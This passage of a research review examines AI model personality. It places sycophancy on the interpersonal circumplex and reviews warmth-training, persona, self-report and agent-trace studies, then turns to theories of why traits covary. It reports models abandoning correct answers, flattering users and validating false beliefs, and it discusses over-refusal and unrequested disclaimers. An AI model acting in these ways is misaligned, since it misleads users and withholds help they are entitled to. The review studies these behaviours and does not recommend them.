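| Dominant | −0.6 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Cold-dominant | −1.2 | 0.85 | −0.85 |
| Cold | −1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Cold-submissive | −0.2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Submissive | 0.8 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Warm-submissive | 1.4 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| **Sum ÷ 4** | | **1.12** | **−0.70** |

The assistant is warm (1.12) and somewhat submissive (−0.70). This puts it at 328 degrees on the circle, closest to the warm-submissive octant. Its distance from the centre, √(1.12² + 0.70²) = 1.32, measures how pronounced the style is.

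The average of the eight scores, called the elevation, is 0.1 here. Adding the same amount to every octant's score raises the elevation but leaves both axis scores unchanged, because the cosines and the sines each add up to zero. This is useful for language models, since a tendency to agree with every item would cancel out of both axis scores.

*Examining Schizotypal Personality Scales Within and Across Interpersonal Circumplex Surfaces* explains how to place an outside measure on the circle too. If the measure has a clear interpersonal theme, its correlations with the eight octants follow a cosine curve that peaks at the measure's position on the circle. Researchers could place sycophancy this way.

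### How one person's style invites another's

The circle is also the basis for a theory of how people respond to each other, called complementarity. People tend to respond to warmth with warmth and to coldness with coldness, but to dominance with submission and vice versa. When one person takes charge of a meeting, for example, it's easier for the others to sit back.

The evidence is stronger for dominance than for warmth. *Variance Decomposition of the Continuous Assessment of Interpersonal Dynamics (CAID) system* tracked the dominance and warmth of parents and teenagers moment to moment as they talked. Dominance correlated at −0.56 between them, so one tended to yield as the other took over, but warmth correlated at only 0.24. Psychologists also disagree about whether complementary partners are happier together than similar ones, according to *The Effects of Psychotherapist's and Clients'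 Interpersonal Behaviors*.

Developers can program complementarity into a chatbot. Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines*, built a simulated patient for training doctors. One model scores each message for agency and communion, and these scores help determine which system prompt the patient model receives next. The designers can make the patient's state move in the same direction as the user's on one axis and opposite to it on the other. They chose this design partly because ordinary assistants often stay friendly however the user behaves, which is not how complementarity works in people.

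If complementarity applied to ordinary assistants, an insistent user would make a model more likely to back down, and a deferential user would make it firmer.

### What sycophancy and assertiveness mean

Dictionaries define sycophancy as servile or insincere flattery, usually of someone powerful. In research on language models, it most often means agreeing with a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. Myra Cheng and colleagues widened the term to "social sycophancy", the excessive protection of a user's positive self-image, which can occur even when a question has no correct answer. At least three behaviours go by the name:

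- **Giving up a correct answer.** The user insists that the capital of France is London, and the model agrees.
- **Excessive praise.** The model calls a weak business plan brilliant.
- **Uncritical validation of feelings.** The model tells an angry user that the anger is justified, without asking what happened.

Different forms of sycophancy may belong in different places on the circle. Abandoning an answer looks submissive, while validating feelings looks warm. Praise is ambiguous, because flattering people to exploit them is calculating, which is closer to the cold-dominant octant than to the warm-submissive one.

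Assertiveness in people means stating a view and holding to it without hostility, so it belongs near the dominant end of the agency axis. Research on language models often uses the word to mean confident phrasing. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) produced assertive text by asking a model to write like a confident CEO and use definitive language. A reply like "You are absolutely right, it is definitely London" would count as assertive by that standard, even though the model has just given up its earlier answer.

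### What the circle predicts

Sycophancy fits most naturally as warm submission, but it could also be excess warmth alone or submission alone. Each placement implies different side effects of training. The next table gives the expected change in sycophancy when training moves a model one unit in a given direction.

| Training target | If sycophancy is excess warmth (0°) | If it is warm submission (315°) | If it is submission (270°) |
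|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer | +1 | +0.71 | 0 |
| Colder | −1 | −0.71 | 0 |
| More assertive | 0 | −0.71 | −1 |
| More agreeable | +0.92 | +0.92 | +0.38 |
| More extraverted | +0.38 | −0.38 | −0.92 |

The last two rows use a link between the circle and the Big Five. Agreeableness and extraversion cover roughly the same plane as communion and agency, turned by about 22.5 degrees:

agreeableness = 0.92 × communion − 0.38 × agency

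extraversion = 0.38 × communion + 0.92 × agency

*PsychAdapter* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses this rotation, but its printed equations swap the two trait names. Following them as printed would score agreeable people as domineering.

If sycophancy is warm submission, assertiveness training should reduce it as much as training for coldness would, without reducing warmth. If it is excess warmth, assertiveness training should have no effect on it. We can therefore test which is right by training for assertiveness or extraversion, but not by training for warmth or agreeableness. The table also assumes that differences between people predict changes within a model, which is often false.

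### Warmth training

Ibrahim and colleagues' study of warm models is the best test of the first two rows. The researchers asked five models questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, both before and after training the models on friendlier replies. Some versions of the questions mentioned the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model or a false belief.

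| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Warmth training clearly increased agreement with false beliefs, as both excess warmth and warm submission predict. But about two-thirds of the increase in errors also appeared when the user stated no belief. Some of the questions invite a popular misconception, so a wrong answer could still be a form of agreement. That is harder to argue for the trivia questions, where errors rose by 4.9 points. Yielding to the user therefore explains only part of the increase in errors.

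The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test, so they had not simply become less capable. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the main effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A model that had become generally submissive would probably have refused less often, although these requests were blunt and may have been too easy to refuse for a small change to show.

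Cold training fits the predictions less well. It should have reduced sycophancy, but in Ibrahim and colleagues' *Nature* paper (April 2026), only Llama-3.1-70B improved, while GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-32B stayed close to their original accuracy. The "cold" replies were also direct and concise, so this training may have raised agency as well as lowered communion.

The results for complementarity are mixed. Warm models made fewer extra errors with deferential users, which fits the theory if deference makes a model firmer. But expressions of closeness or anger made no significant difference, and sadness, which the theory doesn't single out, had the largest effect.

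Two features of the design limit what the study can show about the circle. The training replies contained validating language, so the models partly learned sycophancy directly. The researchers also scored warmth by how much a reply sounded like a friend or mentor rather than a stranger or examiner. A mentor is warm and dominant, and a friend may be neither dominant nor submissive, so the score can't show whether the models moved towards submission.

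### Agreeable personas

In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) prompted 13 small open-weight models to play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model first rated every character on 40 agreeableness items, half of them reverse-keyed. It then replied in character to 4,950 messages that each stated an opinion and asked for agreement. A program searched the replies for phrases that signal agreement or disagreement.

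More agreeable characters agreed with users significantly more often in nine of the 13 models. The correlation was 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.85 for OLMo 3 7B, but only 0.22 for MiniCPM4 8B. It was negative for Gemma 3 1B (−0.20), Yi 6B (−0.29) and GPT-OSS 20B (−0.48). The remaining model, Qwen 3 0.6B, agreed with everything.

Large correlations can correspond to small changes, because some models varied little from character to character. In Llama, a character one standard deviation more agreeable agreed with about 7 percentage points more of the opinions. In GPT-OSS, where the relationship is reversed, the difference is about 1.4 points.

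Whether a model played a character often mattered more than how agreeable the character was. Llama agreed with 36% of the opinions without a persona and an average of 5% when it played the characters. Personas also lowered agreement in the other eight models with a positive correlation, but in none of the remaining four. An agreeable persona can therefore be more sycophantic than a disagreeable one but less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant. The phrase search may contribute to the drop, since it can miss agreement that a character expresses in other words.

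The messages asked for opinions, so agreement was not necessarily an error. The agreeableness score also combined sympathy, which is mainly warm, with avoiding conflict, which is partly submissive. Comparing those two sets of items could show which axis matters more.

### How readers see sycophantic chatbots

Extraversion can separate excess warmth from warm submission. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) measured both extraversion and agreeableness. Participants read a conversation between a user and a chatbot that the researchers had prompted either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user, then rated the chatbot on eight items. The items formed three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. The next table shows the correlations, averaged over two samples of 291 and 295 people.

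| Impression of the chatbot | Overall sycophancy | Uncritical agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Agreeable | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Extraverted | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Trustworthy | −0.10 | 0.01 | −0.30 | 0.25 |

People rated sycophantic chatbots as more agreeable and more extraverted, and the correlation was larger for agreeableness. This fits excess warmth better than warm submission, which predicts a negative correlation between sycophancy and extraversion. Liking the chatbot can't explain the overall pattern, because it would also have raised ratings of trustworthiness, and people didn't rate sycophantic chatbots as more trustworthy.

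The evidence against submission is still weak. The short extraversion questionnaire mostly measures how outgoing or reserved someone is, which has more to do with sociability than with control. The three groups of items also gave different results. Obsequiousness, the most servile, was almost unrelated to empathy. A developer might therefore be able to remove flattery without making a model seem less caring, but removing uncritical agreement might be harder.

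Rehani and colleagues also had GPT, Gemini and Claude models rate 838 conversations on the same scale. The human readers rated the flattering and challenging chatbots only about 0.4 points apart in excitement on a 5-point scale, while the models rated them about 2 points apart. The models probably rated every item according to an overall impression of the chatbot, as human raters do when they show a halo effect. Their ratings would be a poor basis for deciding which forms of sycophancy occur together.

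### Sycophancy as a mixture of traits

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, looked for the ingredients of sycophancy in models' activations. They propose several recipes, each a sum of trait directions. One is:

sycophancy ≈ flexibility + sentimentality − inquisitiveness

A model with this mixture would adapt to the user's view, respond to the user's feelings and seldom question either. Another combination, social confidence and patience with low modesty, would produce strategic flattery. If several combinations lead to sycophancy, two models could be equally sycophantic for different reasons, and a remedy for one might not help the other.

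So far, the researchers have only compared directions, using 200 contrasting pairs of prompts for sycophancy and for each HEXACO trait in four small models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The sycophancy direction was closest to extraversion and also overlapped with honesty-humility, perhaps because both involve modesty. That overlap is evidence against explaining sycophancy as strategic flattery, which requires low modesty. The link with extraversion is again evidence against explaining it as warm submission. But a similar direction doesn't show that extraversion causes sycophancy, and the prompts for both may just have used enthusiastic language.

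Steering gives more direct evidence. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found that suppressing directions for positive emotions such as "loving" and "happy" reduced sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but made the model harsher. On the interpersonal circle, this is the expected result of moving towards the cold end of the communion axis. Assertiveness training is supposed to avoid this harshness.

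### The missing test of assertiveness

No published study seems to have trained or steered a model to be more assertive and then measured both its sycophancy and its warmth. The closest study, *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components* (2025), fine-tuned a model on human ratings of how assertive a text sounds, then removed separate emotional and logical directions from its activations. The study measured how well the model still predicted the ratings, but not whether it kept its position when a user disagreed.

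No study seems to have scored models on all eight octants, either. Vu and colleagues trained an adapter for Gemma-2B and used it to write text for positions around the circle, but they present examples of the text, not octant scores. Pielage and colleagues score messages on the two axes, which can't show whether the octants form a circle. Without octant scores, calling a model "warm-submissive" is an analogy with people rather than a measurement.

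### Approval and uncertainty

The main objection to placing sycophancy on the circle is that a model may yield without any interpersonal style at all. It may be unsure of its answer and treat the user's view as evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model is 60% confident in one of them, and users are right 70% of the time. If the user prefers the other answer, the model's confidence should fall to

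(0.6 × 0.3)/(0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 39%

Switching answers is then reasonable. A model that starts out 90% confident should fall only to 79% and keep its answer. On this account, models should yield mainly when they are unsure, and the user's mood should make no difference. Uncertainty alone therefore cannot easily explain the warmth study's results for sadness, because a user's sadness is not evidence about a medical fact.

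Reward for approval is a stronger rival explanation. Developers often train assistants on human preferences, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may have implicitly rewarded warmth over correctness. Their warmth training used only example replies, with no reward for approval. But the models had already been trained on human preferences, so the warmth training may have strengthened a habit they learned earlier. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that the habit could come from human conversation, in which people often sacrifice honesty for warmth.

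Approval-seeking and submissiveness lead to different behaviour when pleasing the user requires firmness. If a user asks to be told exactly what to do, a model that seeks approval should give confident instructions, while a submissive one should hedge and leave the decision to the user. If a user asks which of two strangers has the better argument, no one present can be offended, so a model that seeks approval has no reason to soften its verdict. A model with a general habit of avoiding conflict might soften it anyway.

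A direct test would train eight adapters, one for each octant, and measure how much each changes the three forms of sycophancy. Researchers could then fit a cosine curve to the changes for each form:

change in sycophancy = e + a cos(θ − φ)

Here θ is the angle of the octant that the adapter targets, e is the effect that all eight adapters share, a is how strongly sycophancy is linked to interpersonal style, and φ is the angle of sycophancy on the circle. If a is close to zero, the circle does not help describe sycophancy. If φ is near 315 degrees, developers could reduce sycophancy by making a model more assertive while keeping its warmth. If φ is near zero, assertiveness training would not help, and developers would have to teach warm disagreement directly, for instance with examples from skilled therapists, as Ibrahim and colleagues propose.

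## Dimensions found in models' own behaviour

Psychologists designed the interpersonal circle, the Big Five and the dark triad to describe people. Language models also have habits that no human questionnaire covers, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for or refusing harmless requests. Researchers can instead list many things that models do, score many models on each one, and see which scores rise and fall together. The resulting factors might describe models better than human ones do.

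### Three hundred statements about assistants

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) starts with 12 tendencies that AI researchers had already studied, including sycophancy, hedging, over-refusal and warmth. For each one, Contreras wrote 20 statements to rate from 1 to 5, about half of them reverse-keyed, and five scenarios, each with four possible responses. One statement about verbosity is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." The statements describe actions rather than feelings, and they avoid words like "always", which tend to get the same answer from every model.

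Twenty-five models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, answered all 300 items 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Contreras then ran a factor analysis on the 240 rated statements and kept the 100 that loaded clearly on a single factor.

| Factor | Statements kept | How a high-scoring model describes itself |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | Adapts to the user, structures its answers, engages |
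| Deference | 26 | Stays within the request, withholds its own judgement |
| Verbosity | 19 | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help |
| Guardedness | 16 | Refuses ambiguous requests, errs on the side of caution |
| Boldness | 10 | Original, confident, opinionated |

Parallel analysis suggested 19 factors, but many were small and hard to interpret. Contreras therefore compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose the five-factor solution because it replicated best and made the most sense. Those five factors account for 31% of the variance in the 240 statements.

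The factors from the first 15 runs matched those from the last 15 with congruence coefficients of at least 0.957, above the usual threshold for equivalence. But both halves came from the same 25 models, so this mainly shows that models repeat their answers. A tougher check is to repeat the analysis without each developer's models in turn. In 13 of 17 cases, every factor still matched the original with a coefficient of at least 0.90, but without OpenAI's four models, the coefficient for verbosity fell to 0.61. Models from one developer share much of their training, so the sample contains fewer than 25 independent cases.

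The five factors do not reproduce the Big Five. Contreras also gave the models a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, and none of the 25 correlations between the two sets of scores was significant after correction for multiple tests. But with so few models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.59 to be significant. The largest was 0.53, between boldness and extraversion, so moderate overlap is quite possible.

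### Opposite statements that count the same way

Contreras's list of retained items shows that he scores all the statements within each of four factors (responsiveness, deference, guardedness and boldness) in the same direction. This is a problem because conflicting self-descriptions can raise the same score. A model gets a higher boldness score by agreeing that it states things plainly without qualification, but also by agreeing that it adds reminders that situations differ, even when answering simple factual questions. Similarly, it gets a higher responsiveness score by denying that it treats instructions as a starting point, and also by denying that it follows them exactly as stated.

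A response bias would produce this result. Reverse-keyed items were supposed to guard against such a bias, but the analysis regrouped the statements so that agreeing always raises the scores for guardedness and boldness and lowers those for responsiveness and deference. Models that tend to agree with any statement would therefore score higher on boldness and lower on responsiveness. Across the 25 models, these two factors correlate at −0.63. The correlations between deference and guardedness (−0.64) and between responsiveness and deference (0.43) are also consistent with a general habit of agreeing.

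A general habit of agreeing with statements can't be the whole explanation, because the other three correlations among these four factors are weak. The models' answers may also depend on how good a statement sounds. Most of the deference statements describe sensible behaviour, such as acknowledging errors directly, and disagreeing with them raises a model's deference score. Every model scored below 2 out of 5. Contreras concludes that every model rejects a deferential description of itself, but the models may simply have agreed with statements that sounded good.

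### Do models behave as they describe themselves?

Contreras also tested the questionnaire against behaviour. He wrote 20 everyday requests, such as one for restaurant recommendations, and collected five replies to each from every model, 2,500 in all. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on five statements, one per factor. Three of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also served as LLM judges. Each scored every reply except those from its own developer's models. The next table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

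| Factor | Self-description and human ratings | Self-description and LLM judges | Human ratings and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| **Average** | **0.09** | **0.13** | **0.51** |

People and LLM judges agreed moderately about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves were almost unrelated to the human ratings. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

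Noise in the human ratings explains only part of this. Because of that noise, even a perfect self-description would have correlated with the ratings at only 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the factor. Four of the five correlations are far below those limits. The correlation for verbosity, 0.40, is 71% of its maximum, but the estimate is uncertain (95% interval −0.18 to 0.70), and self-described verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

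Earlier studies had found a similar gap with human questionnaires, perhaps only because human traits are the wrong ones to ask models about. Contreras argues that his result rules out this explanation. The result does make it less likely, but if response bias dominates the scores, a better-balanced questionnaire about the same habits might predict behaviour better. The raters also judged each factor by a single statement, which did not always match what the questionnaire scale measured. They rated boldness by whether a reply took an original approach, but the boldness scale also covers plain speaking and correcting mistakes without an apology.

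For responsiveness, models' self-descriptions correlated more strongly with LLM judges' ratings (0.53) than with human ratings (0.18), so a researcher who had checked the scale only against LLM judges would have thought it worked well. Adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not remove the correlation with the judges' ratings. A shared idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like may shape both how models describe themselves and how they rate other models' replies. The difference between the two correlations was only just significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras did not correct for testing five factors.

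The study also does not show that models' behaviour has five dimensions, because the factors came from the questionnaire and the raters scored the replies only on those factors.

### One model, 2,500 conversations

*Persona Cartography*, the source of the first set of Big Five adapters, includes a second study in which Baines and colleagues looked for factors without choosing them in advance. They generated 2,500 conversations, each 15 turns long, between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a simulated user. The users came from 25 character types, and the conversations followed 100 scenario scripts. At the end of each conversation, the researchers added 72 questions, one at a time, each with two possible answers. They then ran a factor analysis on the answers, treating each conversation as a separate respondent.

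The researchers found four factors, which they named tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. The scales were reasonably consistent (alphas of 0.72 to 0.87), and the factors partly reappeared with other models.

Treating conversations as individuals avoids the shortage of models, but the resulting factors describe how one small model adapts to its users, which may not be how models differ from one another. All 2,500 "individuals" have the same weights and differ only in what the user said. If upset users get gentler and less instructive replies, tone and didacticism will be related across conversations, even if training the model to be gentler would not make it lecture less. The factors also depend on which users and scenarios the researchers included. The answers are still self-reports, although a model may be able to answer more accurately about a conversation that has just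 ended than about its habits in general.

Baines and colleagues tested what happens when training changes one factor. They trained two adapters for initiative, the factor that accounted for the most variance, one to raise it and one to lower it. The first raised initiative, while the second had a weaker effect that was less specific to initiative. Both lowered epistemic caution.

Caution fell with both the adapter that raises initiative and the one that lowers it. If the two traits were simply opposed, lowering initiative should have made the model more cautious. The drops look more like a side effect of the training itself, similar to the drop in conscientiousness when researchers moved Qwen3.5-4B either way along the extraversion direction. Running the questionnaire on a control adapter would help to check this. So far, a factor drawn from a model's own answers has been no easier to change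 in isolation than the human factors.

### Records of agents at work

Researchers can also study behaviour without questionnaires. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) used published records of AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor. They analysed 27,803 runs by 80 models on 12 kinds of task. They used GPT-OSS-120B to label the actions in each step, such as planning or analysing, and a word-counting program to measure the style of the text.

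This produced 318 features. The researchers adjusted them for the task and for the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. They then kept the 79 features that were stable within a task, carried over to other tasks and differed between models. Separate factor analyses of actions and language gave six factors:

- Planful: says what it will do next at almost every step.
- Deliberate: analyses what it has just seen before acting.
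- Talkative: writes in full sentences rather than terse notes.
- Responsible: writes as if working with the reader, with words like "we", "you" and "please".
- Energetic: narrates its own checking in an upbeat way, as in "let me check".
- Absolutist: uses many words like "never" and "always".

Of the three studies, this one has the best evidence that its factors describe behaviour, because its features come from what models did on real tasks. The factors stayed fairly stable when the researchers left out one kind of task at a time, though "absolutist" was less stable.

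The factor names can be misleading. "Responsible" refers to polite and collaborative wording, so a model could score high on it while doing careless work. The two action factors account for 78% of the variance in the action features, but that figure may be high partly because many of those features overlap by construction. For example, a model that plans at almost every step will also plan after most of its evaluations. If a developer does not publish a model's reasoning, any planning in it goes uncounted, which might be one reason why almost every OpenAI model scored below average on planfulness.

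Zhao and colleagues compared the six factors with the models' answers to a Big Five questionnaire. The correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute value. The reported p-values imply a sample of about 65 models, and with that many, unrelated scores would average about 0.10 by chance. Even the pairs closest in meaning correlated weakly, at 0.12 for planfulness and conscientiousness and 0.07 for energy and extraversion. This agrees with Contreras's finding, which came from different models and a different kind of behaviour.

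Some features may go together partly because new training methods changed them at the same time. Newer models tended to be more planful (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) and less "responsible" (−0.68). Features that change together in this way will form a factor across models, even if changing one doesn't affect the others.

(Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, also measured behaviour, but fixed four dimensions in advance and tested only ten small models, so the study can't show which dimensions emerge.)

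### How the lists compare

No study has measured the same models on all three sets of factors, so we can only compare them by their descriptions.

| What varies | Contreras | Persona Cartography | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence or hedging | Boldness, and the disclaimers in verbosity | Epistemic caution | Absolutist, in part |
| Offering more than the user requested | Verbosity | Initiative | – |
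| Manner towards the user | Responsiveness, in part | Tone | Responsible, energetic |
| Refusing risky requests | Guardedness | – | – |
| Planning and analysis | – | – | Planful, deliberate |

All three lists include dimensions related to confidence and manner. The other dimensions depend heavily on what the researchers measured. Guardedness appears only in the study that included 20 statements about refusing requests, and planning appears only in the study of agents doing long tasks. Starting from models' own habits removes the human categories, but researchers still choose which habits to include.

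Some human traits have rough counterparts in these lists. Tone resembles warmth, and planfulness resembles part of conscientiousness. None of the lists has a clear counterpart to neuroticism. Contreras did write 20 statements about dwelling on the worst outcome and 20 about apologising, but neither group formed its own factor. His 20 statements about warmth didn't either, and the ones he kept are spread over at least three factors.

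Warmth may still be important in models. Ibrahim and colleagues showed in their warmth study that a trait can be easy to train and have serious side effects. Such a trait will not appear as a factor if most developers train their assistants to about the same level of it.

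## Common causes or networks: why traits covary

To predict how changing one of a model's habits will affect the others, a developer needs to know why they occur together, as well as which ones do. Suppose a model is warm, flatters users and avoids bad news. One internal state might produce all three habits, so weakening it would weaken them all. Or the habits might reinforce one another, since a reply that opens with warm praise leaves little room for a blunt warning later. Psychologists disagree about which of these two kinds of explanation accounts for traits that occur together in people.

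### One cause behind several traits

The common-cause view holds that the traits we measure are effects of a latent variable, something we can't observe directly. The idea dates from 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed that general intelligence affects people's scores on all cognitive tests. According to Costantini (2015), a similar view of traits seems widespread in personality research. On this view, extraverts say they like parties and have many friends because extraversion causes both answers.

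If there is a single latent variable η, and all scores are in standard deviations from the average, a person's score on trait i is

xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Here λᵢ is the trait's loading and εᵢ is everything else that affects the trait. The model assumes that the εᵢ of different traits are unrelated. Two traits can then correlate only because both depend on η, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. If traits A, B and C have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, A and B correlate at 0.56, A and C at 0.48, and B and C at 0.42.

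People with the same value of η differ only in their ε, so among those people the three traits are unrelated. Psychologists call this local independence.

### Traits that affect one another

The main alternative to a common cause also came from research on intelligence. Children with better short-term memory learn new strategies more easily, and better strategies help them use their memory more efficiently. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) showed that such mutual help could make test scores correlate without any general intelligence causing the correlation.

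They compare the mind to a lake. In some lakes the water is cleaner and the plants and animals are more varied, so all these measures might correlate across lakes. A biologist would not have to assume a "general lake factor", because the parts of an ecosystem affect one another. In their model, the strength xᵢ of each mental process changes over time as follows:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

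The first part describes growth that levels off at a limit Kᵢ, which differs from person to person. The second part describes the help from the other processes, where Mᵢⱼ is how much process j helps process i. The parameter aᵢ sets the speed of growth.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each and drew each person's limits independently, so no shared cause made someone good at everything. When the processes didn't affect each other, the final scores were uncorrelated. When every process slightly strengthened every other (M = 0.05), the scores correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted them well. A second simulation with a true common cause gave almost the same results. With mutual strengthening, though, people may score highly for different reasons, one because of an excellent memory and another because of a gift for language.

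Cramer, van der Sluis and colleagues (2012) applied the same idea to personality in *Dimensions of Normal Personality as Networks in Search of Equilibrium*. For example, someone who likes parties goes to more of them, gets better at talking to strangers, and then enjoys parties more. On this view, "extraversion" names a set of feelings, thoughts and behaviours that reinforce one another, and a factor only summarises the links between them. In a reply, Wilt (2012) quotes a comparison with a flock, which emerges from its birds' coordinated flight.

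### Why correlations often can't decide

Network researchers usually measure the link between two traits by their partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after removing whatever the other traits predict. For A and B in the example above, it is

(0.56 − 0.48 × 0.42)/√((1 − 0.48²)(1 − 0.42²)) = 0.45

The same calculation gives 0.33 for A and C and 0.21 for B and C. A network with these three links produces exactly the same correlations as the common cause, so the correlations alone can't show which one produced them.

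Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues (2017), in *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics*, show that the equivalence is much more general. Consider a set of yes/no answers, coded +1 and −1, in which every answer influences every other equally. The probability of a given set of answers then depends on the square of their sum s, through the term exp(σs²), where σ is the strength of the influence. A standard identity turns this term into an integral:

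exp(σs²) = ∫ (1/√π) exp(2√σ sθ − θ²) dθ

Inside the integral, s is no longer squared. Since s is a sum, the exponential splits into a separate factor for each answer, so the answers are independent for any fixed θ. The same would be true if θ were a common cause of the answers, but here θ is only a device for rewriting the formula.

Marsman and colleagues describe selection as a third source of correlations. Suppose half of all candidate models are accurate and half are polite, independently of each other, and developers release the candidates that are accurate, polite or both. Among the released models, accuracy and politeness correlate at −0.5, although neither affects the other and they have no common cause.

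Some versions of the two theories do predict different patterns of correlation. *Latent Variable Models and Networks* (van Bork et al., 2021) compares a single common cause with a sparse network, in which many pairs of traits have no direct link. Under a single common cause, every partial correlation must lie between zero and the ordinary correlation. In a sparse network, some partial correlations can be exactly zero, have the opposite sign to the ordinary correlation, or be stronger than it.

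Van Bork and colleagues built a test that counts the partial correlations that changed sign or grew stronger, and tried it on simulated data whose true structure they knew. With ten variables and about half of the possible links missing, the test correctly identified a network 43% of the time with 200 respondents, 83% with 500 and 94% with 2,000. It correctly identified a common cause 80 to 90% of the time at every sample size. With only five variables, it identified a network 61% of the time even with 2,000 respondents. Five Big Five scores from a few dozen language models would therefore be far too little data for this test.

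They also applied the test to 414 people's answers to a nine-item procrastination questionnaire, which earlier studies had described with a single factor. The observed count had a probability of 0.246 under the best-fitting sparse network and 0.020 under the best-fitting single factor. The network still did better when the researchers gave the reverse-keyed items their own factor. This is moderate evidence for a network, but both models could be wrong.

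### What an intervention reveals

Two theories of why symptoms covary can fit the same correlations but predict different results from a treatment. Van Bork and colleagues show this with insomnia, a symptom of depression. If depression is a common cause that produces each symptom separately, a pill that acts only on sleep will leave the other symptoms unchanged. If the symptoms affect one another, better sleep should improve concentration, which may then reduce worry.

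The table below shows the same contrast with numbers. The first two rows use the loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The third describes a network in which a one-unit rise in any trait raises each of the others by 0.3.

| Intervention | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause: push A by 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Common cause: push the cause by 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Network: push A by 1 | 1.35 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

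In the network, the push on A raises B and C, which then raise A and each other by smaller amounts each round.

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The push itself | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First round of effects | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Second round | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Third round | 0.054 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| All later rounds | 0.112 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| **Total** | **1.346** | **0.577** | **0.577** |

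The totals follow from a formula that van der Maas and colleagues derive for the final state of their model, x = (I − M)⁻¹K. M is the table of mutual effects, I is the identity matrix, and K contains each trait's own limit, which the push raises.

If people's limits vary independently and by the same amount, every pair of traits in this network correlates at 0.76. B moves 43% as far as A (0.58/1.35), not the 76% a forecaster would expect from treating the correlation as an effect, so the correlation can exaggerate the spillover even when traits do affect each other. If a common cause had produced the same correlation, B wouldn't move at all.

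Small changes in the strength of the links can also have large effects. With mutual effects of 0.45 instead of 0.3, the same push would raise A by 3.8 and each of the others by 3.1. At 0.5 or above, the traits would drive each other up without limit.

In practice, a treatment aimed at one symptom may accidentally affect the common cause. Van Bork and colleagues point out that the symptoms should then change in proportion to their loadings on that cause, whereas in a network each symptom's change depends on how it connects to the treated one. So if changing one trait affects others through a common cause, those others should move in the same proportions whichever trait is the target.

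We can roughly check this against two studies described earlier. In the models that Lulla and colleagues trained on dark traits, the untargeted traits always rose in the same order. That fits a common cause, but it would also happen if some scales were easier to raise than others.

The trait changes produced by the Big Five adapters for Qwen3.5-4B don't fit a single common cause. A single cause would have moved agreeableness and conscientiousness in a fixed proportion, but training that raised extraversion moved them in opposite directions, and training that raised intellect lowered both. There must be at least two causes, and one may be the general decline in careful answers described earlier.

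Marsman and colleagues note that even interventions can't distinguish the common-cause theory from the network theory if the effects feed back into the cause. Suppose extraversion is a common cause, but going to parties also makes people more extraverted in general. Getting them to go to more parties will then change their other habits, as the network theory would also predict.

### Objections to both views

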